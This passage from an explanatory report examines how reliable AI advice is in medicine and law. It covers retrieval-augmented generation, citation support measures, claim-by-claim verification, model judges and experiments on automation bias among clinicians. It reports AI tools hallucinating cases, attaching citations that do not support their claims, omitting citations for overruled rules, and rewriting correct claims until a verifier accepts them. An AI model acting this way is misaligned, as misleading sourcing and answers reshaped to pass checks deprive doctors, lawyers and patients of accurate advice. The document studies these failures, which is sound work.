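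Okumura interprets this as practical settings suppressing caution, but the academic prompt asked for an examination "from the perspective of causal relationships", which is close to asking for the caution being measured. When Okumura then asked the models to reconsider the causal relationships, 73% to 100% of the responses were cautious. A safer conclusion is that the models can identify the problem but rarely mention it unprompted when someone wants a plan, so a doctor or manager who doesn't ask will usually get the advice without the warning.

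### How retrieval-augmented generation works and where it fails

Retrieval-augmented generation is meant to give the advice a real basis by supplying the model with documents. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common set-up. Developers split the documents into passages called chunks, and software converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a doctor asks a question, the system converts it in the same way, finds the chunks with the closest numbers and adds them to the prompt. The language model then writes an answer from the question and the chunks.

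Giving a model the relevant documents can help a great deal. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* tested models on 130 questions about US neurology guidelines, asking each question four times. With the guideline documents supplied, GPT-4o's correct answers rose from 60% to 87%, and its wrong answers fell from 12% to 4%. The rest were inaccurate but not plainly wrong. GPT-4o is old, and newer models know more to begin with, so they may gain less.

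The method can fail at each step. The search may find text that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, and it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. When they asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case by another judge with a plaintiff named William Luther.

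According to Masimov and colleagues, splitting documents into large chunks buries the relevant recommendation in other text, while splitting them into small ones can lose the context needed to interpret it, such as which patients it covers. Even when the prompt contains the right passage, the model may misread it or apply a more common rule from its training instead.

Magesh and colleagues compared each tool's answers with the documents it had retrieved to find what caused the hallucinations. The table gives the share of each tool's hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. Some answers had more than one cause.

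| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply (wrong court or statute, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error in reasoning or reading | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most. The Westlaw tool often found useful documents but then reached the wrong conclusion from them, and better search alone would not fix that.

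The way a tool displays citations can make its errors harder to catch. Several Westlaw answers stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system adds citations after writing the text and leaves out cases that Westlaw has flagged as no longer good law. If so, lawyers get no citation to check for the claims most likely to be false.

The study became well known because it contradicted the companies' marketing, including LexisNexis's claim of "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues registered 202 questions in advance, ran them in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong, or if it was right but cited a source that did not support it, so their term includes many of what this report calls unsupported recommendations. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI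 hallucinated on more than one question in six, and the Westlaw tool on a third. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without documents.

The questions were deliberately hard, so these rates do not estimate how often lawyers encountered such errors in daily work. The Westlaw tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make at least one mistake. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, and the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

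*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of court cases involving AI hallucinations, which had 2,203 entries, 1,264 of them from 2026. The rise in cases may reflect wider use and closer scrutiny more than worse tools. In one US federal case that October, the person who wrote the filings admitted relying on legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

### Measuring whether citations support the text

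Two measures describe how well an answer's citations work. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define them as follows:

- **Citation recall:** the share of statements that their citations fully support.
- **Citation precision:** the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

Suppose an answer has four statements. The first has two citations that both support it, the second has one that supports it, the third has one that does not, and the fourth has none. Two of the four statements are supported, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations support their statements, so precision is 75%. Both measures are necessary because a system can inflate either one alone. It could raise recall by attaching dozens of documents to every sentence, which the doctor would then have to search through. It could reach perfect precision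 by providing a citation for one easily supported statement and none for the rest.

In early 2023, across four AI search engines, an average of 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Answers that people found more helpful often had less accurate citations, possibly because some systems copied closely from web pages, which made the citations accurate but the text less relevant to the question.

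SourceCheckup applied a similar test to medicine. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the study, describes the method. GPT-4 writes a question based on a medical web page, and the model under test answers it and lists its sources. GPT-4 then splits the answer into individual statements and checks each against every listed source. A statement counts as supported if any source backs it, even one that the answer attached to a different sentence. GPT-4's verdicts matched the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

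The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that no listed source supported. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers contained at least one such statement. Most answers make several statements, so if the unsupported ones were scattered at random, far more than half of the answers would contain one. They therefore seem to cluster, and a doctor who finds one has reason to check the rest of the answer more closely.

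An unsupported statement can still be true, because a model may reproduce a fact from its training data and cite a source that does not mention it. The figures measure how often a reader who followed the links would fail to find support, not how often the reader would be misled about medicine.

More recent models cite real, relevant pages much more reliably, but those pages often still don't support the claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research general questions on the web and write reports with citations. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the cited page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 77%, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%.

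As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models confuse facts from different pages when there are too many to combine.

These figures probably make the citations look somewhat worse than they are. The software that paired claims with sources treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, although it may have been meant for only the last one. The automated judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported. Neither rule easily explains why support fell so sharply as searching increased, since both applied throughout. Doctors will now almost always get a working link to a relevant page, so the link is little evidence that the page supports the advice.

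### Checking an answer claim by claim

A more demanding approach is to write the answer first, check each claim in it against the guideline, and rewrite the claims that fail. Masimov and colleagues audited this "verify-and-revise" method in November 2026 on four European cardiology guidelines. They wrote 160 questions, 100 of them about patients from published case reports, and a practising doctor approved every question. The method has five stages:

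1. **Generation.** GPT-5.4 answers the question from memory, in six or seven sentences and without hedging.
2. **Decomposition.** A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, splits the answer into single claims and labels each as a statement about the guideline or about the patient.
3. **Retrieval.** For each guideline claim, a search finds the five closest passages in the guidelines.
4. **Verification.** GPT-4.1-mini compares the claim with the passages and marks it as supported, refuted or unverifiable.
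5. **Correction.** GPT-5.4 rewrites the refuted claims, and the new answer goes through the checks again, up to three times.

The team ran every question three times under each of four search set-ups, which gave 1,920 final answers. Most studies of such systems assume that a claim marked as refuted is wrong. Masimov and colleagues instead examined all 606 claims that the verifier refuted on its first pass:

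| What the flagged claim turned out to be | Claims |
|---|---|
| True hallucination: it contradicted the guideline | 284 |
| Verifier error: it agreed with the guideline | 235 |
| Correct according to another source, and not contradicted by the guideline | 50 |
| Based on a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Fewer than half of the flags were therefore genuine errors. A hospital that accepted every flag would think the model had made about twice as many errors as the verifier correctly identified.

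Many of the 284 errors were repeats across runs, and only 59 were distinct. Of these, 42% were wrong numbers, such as an incorrect threshold or dose, and 24% changed the strength or direction of a recommendation. Another 14% gave the wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence, and 10% applied a correct rule to the wrong group of patients. Only 10% cited a part of the guideline for something it did not contain. Most of the errors were close to real recommendations, so a reviewer looking for invented content would have missed them.

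A single run caught only 36% to 41% of the 59 errors, depending on the search set-up. Combining three runs raised this to between 71% and 80%. The extra runs cost under two cents per answer. These percentages overstate the share of errors the method catches, because the 59 include only errors that at least one run flagged.

Correction repaired many errors but introduced others. If the verifier rejects a correct claim, the rewriting model is instructed to fix it, and may make it false or weaken it until the verifier accepts it. Of 75 distinct claims that the verifier had wrongly rejected, 15 ended up as errors. In the final answers, 49 of the claims still marked as refuted were wrong, and correction had introduced 17 of those 49.

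Those 49 errors appeared in 32 of the 1,920 answers, or 1.7%. The number of erroneous claims fell from 284 to 49, or about sixfold. Masimov and colleagues report a roughly tenfold reduction, but they compare 284 claims with 32 answers.

A larger problem is that the 1.7% counts only claims that the verifier was still rejecting at the end. To estimate what the verifier had missed, the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the team estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). Each answer had about seven accepted claims on average, so if the errors are spread at random, roughly a fifth of answers would contain a mistake that the verifier had accepted. The interval allows anything from about 5% to 40%, and even that range is uncertain because one doctor made all the judgements.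 The mistakes the doctor found were again small deviations, such as the threshold of 175 beats per minute.

The method also does not check whether a guideline applies to the individual patient. It marks claims about the patient as unverifiable by default, because a general guideline cannot confirm them. In the blood thinner case, it could detect a misquoted dosing rule, but not that the kidney result was missing from the record or that the woman did not meet the rule's conditions, so someone still has to compare the advice with her data.

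### Models as judges

All of these automated checks depend on one model judging what another has written. In October 2026, Liu, Xue and colleagues compared six such judges in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. Five were decision models, which return a verdict and a probability instead of writing text, and the sixth was GPT-6 Sol, a general language model. In the most relevant test, the judges had to decide whether each of 2,675 answers based on supplied documents contained anything that the documents contradicted or did not support.

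Three judges each scored about 82.6% on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad answers a judge catches and the share of good answers it passes. But they made very different mistakes. The last two columns of the table apply their error rates to a hypothetical batch of 1,000 answers, 50 of which contain something unsupported.

| Judge | Bad answers missed | Good answers flagged | Missed in the batch | False alarms in the batch |
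|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 16 | 30 |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 10 | 137 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 3 | 274 |

A hospital using GPT-6 Sol would let only 3 of the 50 bad answers through, but its staff would have to review 321 flagged answers to find the other 47. With Perplexity Decider, they would review about 64 and miss 16. A single accuracy score doesn't show this difference. The better choice depends on how much harm a missed error does, how much time the reviewers have, and how common bad answers are. In the test, 35% of answers were bad, so a far larger share of the flags would have been correct.

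Sending reviewers only the verdicts the judge is unsure about would save them time, but it would work poorly when the judge is GPT-6 Sol. Across the five types of error that Liu and colleagues tested, the model stated at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts contained 69% of its mistakes.

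## Automation bias: what it is and how to measure it

Automated checks let some unsupported advice through, so the last chance to catch it falls to the person who receives it, and automation bias makes that person more likely to miss it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s, in research related to aviation, and described two kinds of mistake that giving automated advice too much weight can cause:

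- **Commission error:** acting on wrong automated advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. The assistant recommends a reduced dose because of a kidney test that does not exist, and the doctor signs.
- **Omission error:** missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The woman takes a second drug that interacts with her blood thinner, the assistant gives no warning, and the doctor does not look for interactions herself.

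*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that produced both. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a marker on a moving target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six other times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

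Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by checking the gauges or the map. The aid caused these mistakes but improved performance overall. Students with it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

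### Complacency, anchoring, justified trust and aversion

Complacency means monitoring a machine too little because it seems reliable. A doctor who signs fifty prescriptions without opening the patients' records may be complacent even if all fifty are correct, whereas a commission error occurs only when the advice is wrong. Complacency overlaps with automation bias because, as Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) point out in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, following advice without checking it closely resembles failing to watch an automatic process. But automation bias also covers people who see the contrary evidence and follow the advice anyway.

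Anchoring is the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates toward it, wherever the number comes from. Suppose the assistant estimates the woman's yearly risk of stroke at 8%, and the doctor, who would have said 4% on her own, settles on 6%. If the same estimate from a colleague would have moved her just as far, the effect isn't due to automation.

A related measure, weight on advice, is the distance a person moves from their own estimate after seeing advice, divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. Someone who moves from 4% to 6% after seeing advice of 8% has a weight of 0.5. This measures how far the advice moved them, but not whether moving was a mistake. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 medical studies, two of which used this measure.

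Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option. Relying heavily on a system with a proven record on similar cases can be justified trust rather than bias. Questionnaires are a poor guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation.

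The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice from an algorithm when they would have accepted the same advice from a person. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which clinicians accepted advice more often when told it came from another human. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". A hospital has to watch for both, since a warning that makes doctors more suspicious of wrong advice may also make them reject more right advice.

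### Why people defer to machines

Researchers have proposed several explanations for automation bias, and more than one may apply to the same decision. The simplest is that people skip checking when it seems unlikely to be worth the effort. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) cites research in which people over-relied on AI less when a correct answer was worth more to them. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments with a simulated life-support system, in which most people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings needed to verify it.

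Skitka's results fit this explanation less well. Students with the aid found the task just as difficult as students without it, reported as much effort, and tracked the target no better, so these measures give no sign that the aid saved them effort.

A second explanation is limited attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of earlier experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated task for a person's attention. Skitka's simulator created this competition because tracking the target required constant attention.

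In the 2012 experiments by Manzey and colleagues, a simulator hid each reading until the participant clicked on it, so the researchers could record who had looked. The results suggested three routes to a commission error. Some people did not check everything, some saw contrary evidence and discounted it, and some opened the contrary reading without taking it in, which the researchers compare to "looking but not seeing". People in the last group had already done the work of checking, so a wish to save effort does not easily explain their error.

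People may also defer because they think the machine knows better. Skitka's students made more commission errors if they believed the aid improved their accuracy (a correlation of 0.59). In one study reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, people agreed with AI advice more often when it was phrased as an instruction than as neutral information. But on average, Skitka's students underestimated the aid. They put its reliability at about 82%, when it was 94%, and all of them remembered that the gauges were always accurate. Overestimating the aid's accuracy therefore cannot fully explain why they followed it over gauges they knew were more reliable.

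Finally, people may feel that the machine shares the responsibility. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). This is weak evidence that the feeling causes the errors, because the 39 students answered the questions after the experiment, and having followed the aid may have led some of them to describe it as responsible.

People also tend to do less when they share a task. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and having a second person made no significant difference. If both members of a pair had watched as carefully as someone working alone, and their lapses had been independent, pairs would have missed only about 0.6 events. Sharing responsibility seems to have reduced effort, but the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication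 problems to work through, so divided attention could also explain the result.

### Two measures of reliance

Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures, one for taking good advice and one for resisting bad advice. A person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer.

- **Relative AI reliance:** among the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
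- **Relative self-reliance:** among the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

The table gives invented results for two doctors who each answer the same 200 yes-or-no questions about whether a patient should get the reduced dose.

| Doctor's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Doctor A: right in the end | Doctor B: right in the end |
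|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 | 22 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 12 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 200 | 152 | 152 |

Doctor A's relative AI reliance is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 12 out of 30, or 40%. Doctor B scores 55% and 67%. Neither measure uses the 130 cases in which the first answer matched the advice, because a doctor who keeps an answer that matches the advice may be relying on the AI or on their own judgment.

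Relative self-reliance therefore differs from the catch rate, the share of all wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects. The AI was wrong in 50 cases and Doctor A rejected its advice in 12 of them, so her catch rate is 24%. The difference comes from the 20 cases where she had made the same mistake as the AI.

### What average accuracy hides

Both doctors improved from 70% to 76% with the AI's help, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy would see no difference between them. But Doctor A changed 18 correct answers to wrong ones, while Doctor B changed only 10. Those patients would have received the right dose if the doctor had never seen the advice.

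Accuracy hides these losses because a good AI is wrong in only a small share of cases, and the person is right in only some of those, so gains elsewhere can easily outweigh the losses. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), so the improvement did not come from catching more of the AI's errors.

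The two measures can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations with examples took more good advice than people whose explanations only pointed to important features, but abandoned more of their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. Both effects were statistically significant, though their size was very uncertain.

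Many studies do not report the figures needed to measure automation bias. Raees and Papangelis selected 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, over-reliance or under-reliance, but only nine reported relative self-reliance. Of the 45 medical studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 33 measured performance, mostly as accuracy. Thirteen analysed right and wrong advice separately, but only two used agreement with wrong advice as a measure of clinicians' behaviour.

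Researchers also need to read the two measures together. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the chosen reviews. Without explanations, people kept 72% of their right answers when the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance), which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But when people were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 30% of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept their wrong answer the other 70%. Keeping right and wrong answers at almost the same rate looks more like a general reluctance to switch than an ability to spot errors. When the AI highlighted the words behind its advice, people kept 69% of their right answers and 61% of their wrong ones, a modest sign that they could tell good advice from bad.

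Neither measure captures omission errors. Both compare advice with an answer the person has already given, but an omission error typically happens because the system gives no alert and the person sees no reason to look. Asking a doctor to check for drug interactions before she sees the AI's output prompts the search she might have skipped. To measure omissions, researchers need a comparison group that works on the same cases without the system, as in Skitka's first experiment. Asking for a first answer may also change how people treat the advice that follows, so scores from such tests may not match behaviour in ordinary use.

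### When deferring is the best policy

Suppose a person is right on 71% of yes-or-no questions and an AI on 90%, and their errors are independent, so knowing that one of them is wrong reveals nothing about the other. For 1,000 questions, the expected results are:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 639 | 71 |
| Person wrong | 261 | 29 |

The person and the AI disagree on 332 questions, and the AI is right on 261 of them (about 79%). If the person always defers, 900 final answers will be right, compared with 710 if they never do. Deferring in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, would give 805. Always deferring is therefore the best simple policy, yet it gives a relative self-reliance of zero, because the person gives up their correct answer in all 71 disagreements where the AI is wrong. Judged by that measure alone, someone making the best use of the available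 information would appear as biased as possible.

Schemmer and colleagues accept this point for errors that follow no recognisable pattern. If nobody can tell which advice is wrong, people should always follow an AI that performs better than they do on average. Following wrong advice is therefore not by itself proof of bias.

To score above 900, the person has to tell good advice from bad. The AI is right in 261 of the disagreements and the person in 71, so the person must be more than about 3.7 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. Someone who kept half of their right answers, for example, would have to keep fewer than about 14% of their wrong ones. The people judging hotel reviews fell far short of that ratio.

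A doctor might manage it if she knows something the assistant does not. If the woman mentions that she stopped taking a drug last week but the record still lists it, the assistant's general accuracy of 90% is a poor guide to the accuracy of its advice on that drug. The calculation also counts all mistakes as equally harmful. If a missed stroke is much worse than a needless full dose, the doctor may be right to insist on the full dose even when the assistant is more likely to be correct.

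The doctor can also look for more evidence. Suppose a check of the record takes two minutes and always settles the question. Checking all 332 disagreements would take about 11 hours and raise the number of right answers from 900 to 971. That is about nine minutes for each mistake avoided, which is a good use of time if the mistake could cause a stroke, but perhaps not if it would only send a routine letter to the wrong folder. A doctor who skips an easy check when the stakes are high is giving the advice more weight than it deserves, even though the AI is usually right. Checking only disagreements would still miss the 29 cases in which the doctor and the AI are both wrong.

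To show automation bias, researchers need evidence of what the person knew and could have found out, as well as their final answer. Skitka's first experiment makes a strong case because the students knew that another source on the same screen was perfectly accurate, and a comparison group without the aid caught nearly all the events the aid failed to announce. A log of which readings people opened, like the one Manzey and colleagues kept, helps researchers distinguish people who never checked from those who checked but discounted what they saw.

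Researchers can also tell participants how reliable each source is. Skitka designed written scenarios in which an automated aid and a traditional gauge disagree, and participants learn that each is 99%, 80% or 50% reliable. Someone who sides with an 80% reliable aid over a 99% reliable gauge, with nothing else to distinguish them, is following the less reliable source. To test whether the bias is specific to automation, researchers can give all participants the same advice with the same stated accuracy, but tell half of them that it came from a human colleague. If people follow it equally often in both cases, they may be giving too much weight to advice in general.

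## Experiments on whether people follow wrong AI advice

To test for automation bias, researchers deliberately give people wrong advice and record whether they follow it. A wrong answer that matches the advice suggests automation bias but doesn't prove it, because the person might have made the same mistake without the advice. Experiments differ in how well they rule this out, which partly explains why their results vary so widely.

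Skitka's students, who followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, were novices at a simple flight simulator. Doctors have years of training in the judgements they make, but they can also fail to reject wrong advice. In a 2021 pilot study, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners assessed skin lesions with a fictitious AI tool. Correct advice raised their share of correct diagnoses from 73.6% to 86.8%. When the advice was wrong, only 10% of the doctors correctly disagreed with it.

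Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, after seeing a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The tool was simulated, and 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The experiment is one of nine studies covered by *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

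These drops are steep, but they compare images that came with right suggestions to images that came with wrong ones, so they do not show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have misgraded unaided. Sánchez treats findings from simulated reading experiments as hypotheses to test further.

### Erroneous advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) tested whether training protects doctors from following wrong AI advice. The 44 participants, all registered physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. In mid-2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations that the researchers had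 altered to include errors in three of the six cases. Using the advice was optional, and all participants could also consult the usual sources.

Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, physicians were still right about 62% of the time on those cases, so they usually either noticed the error or reached the right diagnosis without the advice.

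The trial had no group working without AI. Physicians in the comparison group had correct recommendations, so the difference between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial is strong evidence that the quality of advice affects even trained doctors' decisions, but weaker evidence of how many of their mistakes the advice caused.

Nurses did worse in an online experiment reported in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026). Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong. They rejected 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, a catch rate of 50%, and 112 of 680 correct ones, a false rejection rate of 16%. The true catch rate may be slightly lower, because the researchers counted 50 missing responses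 as rejections.

Participants learned after each case whether the advice had been right, and scored points for judging it correctly. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the right ones, by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, so many of them seem to have had some doubt about advice they then accepted. The nurses judged diagnoses and treatment advice, which is not most nurses' main work. The panel company did not check their credentials for the researchers.

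Surgeons also tend to judge a model's reasoning too favourably at first. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery scenarios. The surgeons then saw reference answers written by experts and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.6% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% the other way. Most ratings did not change, however, and rating an answer favourably is different from operating on the basis of it.

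### Outcomes that contradict the AI

In those experiments, people had to spot the error from the case itself. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would discover that an AI was wrong by watching what happened to their patients. In two experiments with 223 physicians in total, each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity to it. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

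| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "lowly sensitive" (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
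| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because the labels led physicians to withhold a useful drug from more of the second group. The label would have seemed correct to a physician who looked only at who got better.

It is debatable how much blame the physicians deserve for continuing to trust the labels. On average, a physician in the first experiment gave the drug to about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With groups that small, recovery rates would differ by more than 14 percentage points about a third of the time by chance, so the evidence against the AI was weak. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a classification system may be reasonable when a doctor knows nothing about the disease. Participants probably also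 assumed that someone had validated the system.

The participants' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because patients recovered just as often without the drug. But people commonly overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, and no group in the experiment treated patients without labels. Only the 20-point gap between the two ratings can therefore be attributed to the AI, not the whole illusion. Even that gap may have little to do with AI, because an earlier version of the experiment found the same pattern with members of the public and labels that were not explicitly described as coming from an AI.

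### Studies that found less deference

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with predictions from a working AI model, which made its own errors. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, an expert replaced a right estimate with a wrong one that matched the AI. In another 29, the AI led an expert from a wrong estimate to a right one. The experts' estimates were still closer to the true percentage on average, off by 12 points instead of about 14.

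The 7% is low mainly because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. A better measure is how often experts abandoned a correct estimate when the AI was wrong. If the expert was right and the AI wrong in, say, 150 assessments, the 38 reversals would give a rate of 25%. But no group repeated the task without the AI to show how often experts change their estimates anyway. Pathologists often disagree about tumour cell percentages, so some of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency between two estimates of the same image.

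In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 sets of skin lesion images as benign or malignant, first alone and then with advice from an AI. They told participants that the AI was 80% accurate and set its advice to be wrong in 5 of the 24 cases.

| Dermatologist's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Right in the end |
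|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 |

The dermatologists kept 86% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, so it misled them in only 82 cases, or 1.5% of the total. But they also kept 90% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. Like the people who judged hotel reviews for Schemmer and colleagues, they seem to have been generally reluctant to change their answers rather than good at spotting errors. For every right answer they gave up, they kept about 15 wrong ones that the AI had right. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, when copying the AI every time would have given 79%.

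The scoring exaggerates this somewhat. Participants answered on a sliding scale, and Küper and colleagues counted anything near the middle as wrong, so some of the "wrong" first answers were expressions of doubt. A dermatologist could also move towards the advice without crossing the scoring cutoff. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that doctors normally show automation bias. Sánchez describes a similar result from a trial of diagnostic reasoning, in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

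### Errors that would have happened anyway

The dermatologists' table also shows that counting wrong final answers can greatly overstate automation bias. When the AI was wrong, the dermatologists ended up wrong in 625 of 1,115 cases (56%), but in 543 of those 625 they had already been wrong before they saw the advice.

An experiment can also expose this without asking for a first answer. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients played by a language model. Another AI system listened and generated possible diagnoses throughout. The researchers randomized, case by case, whether the doctor could see these diagnoses, so they could count how often doctors agreed with the AI's mistakes when its suggestions were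 hidden.

The AI's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 consultations where doctors saw it, and their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of them (56.9%). It was also wrong in 47 consultations where doctors did not see it, and their first diagnosis matched it in 19 (40.4%). If the doctors who saw the wrong suggestion would otherwise have made the same mistake 40.4% of the time, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened without the AI, and seeing its suggestion caused only about 8.

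A doctor and an AI may well make the same mistake independently. The cases were deliberately hard, and symptoms that suggest the wrong disease to a doctor are likely to lead a model to it too. The AI also received only the answers to the questions the doctor chose to ask. A doctor who suspected a stomach problem and asked only about digestion would have given the AI evidence for the same suspicion.

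The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant (P = .09). After adjustment, the estimated effect of seeing wrong advice was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to 37), so the data are compatible with anything from no automation bias to a large amount. A trial would need about 140 wrong-advice consultations in each group, nearly three times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the size observed.

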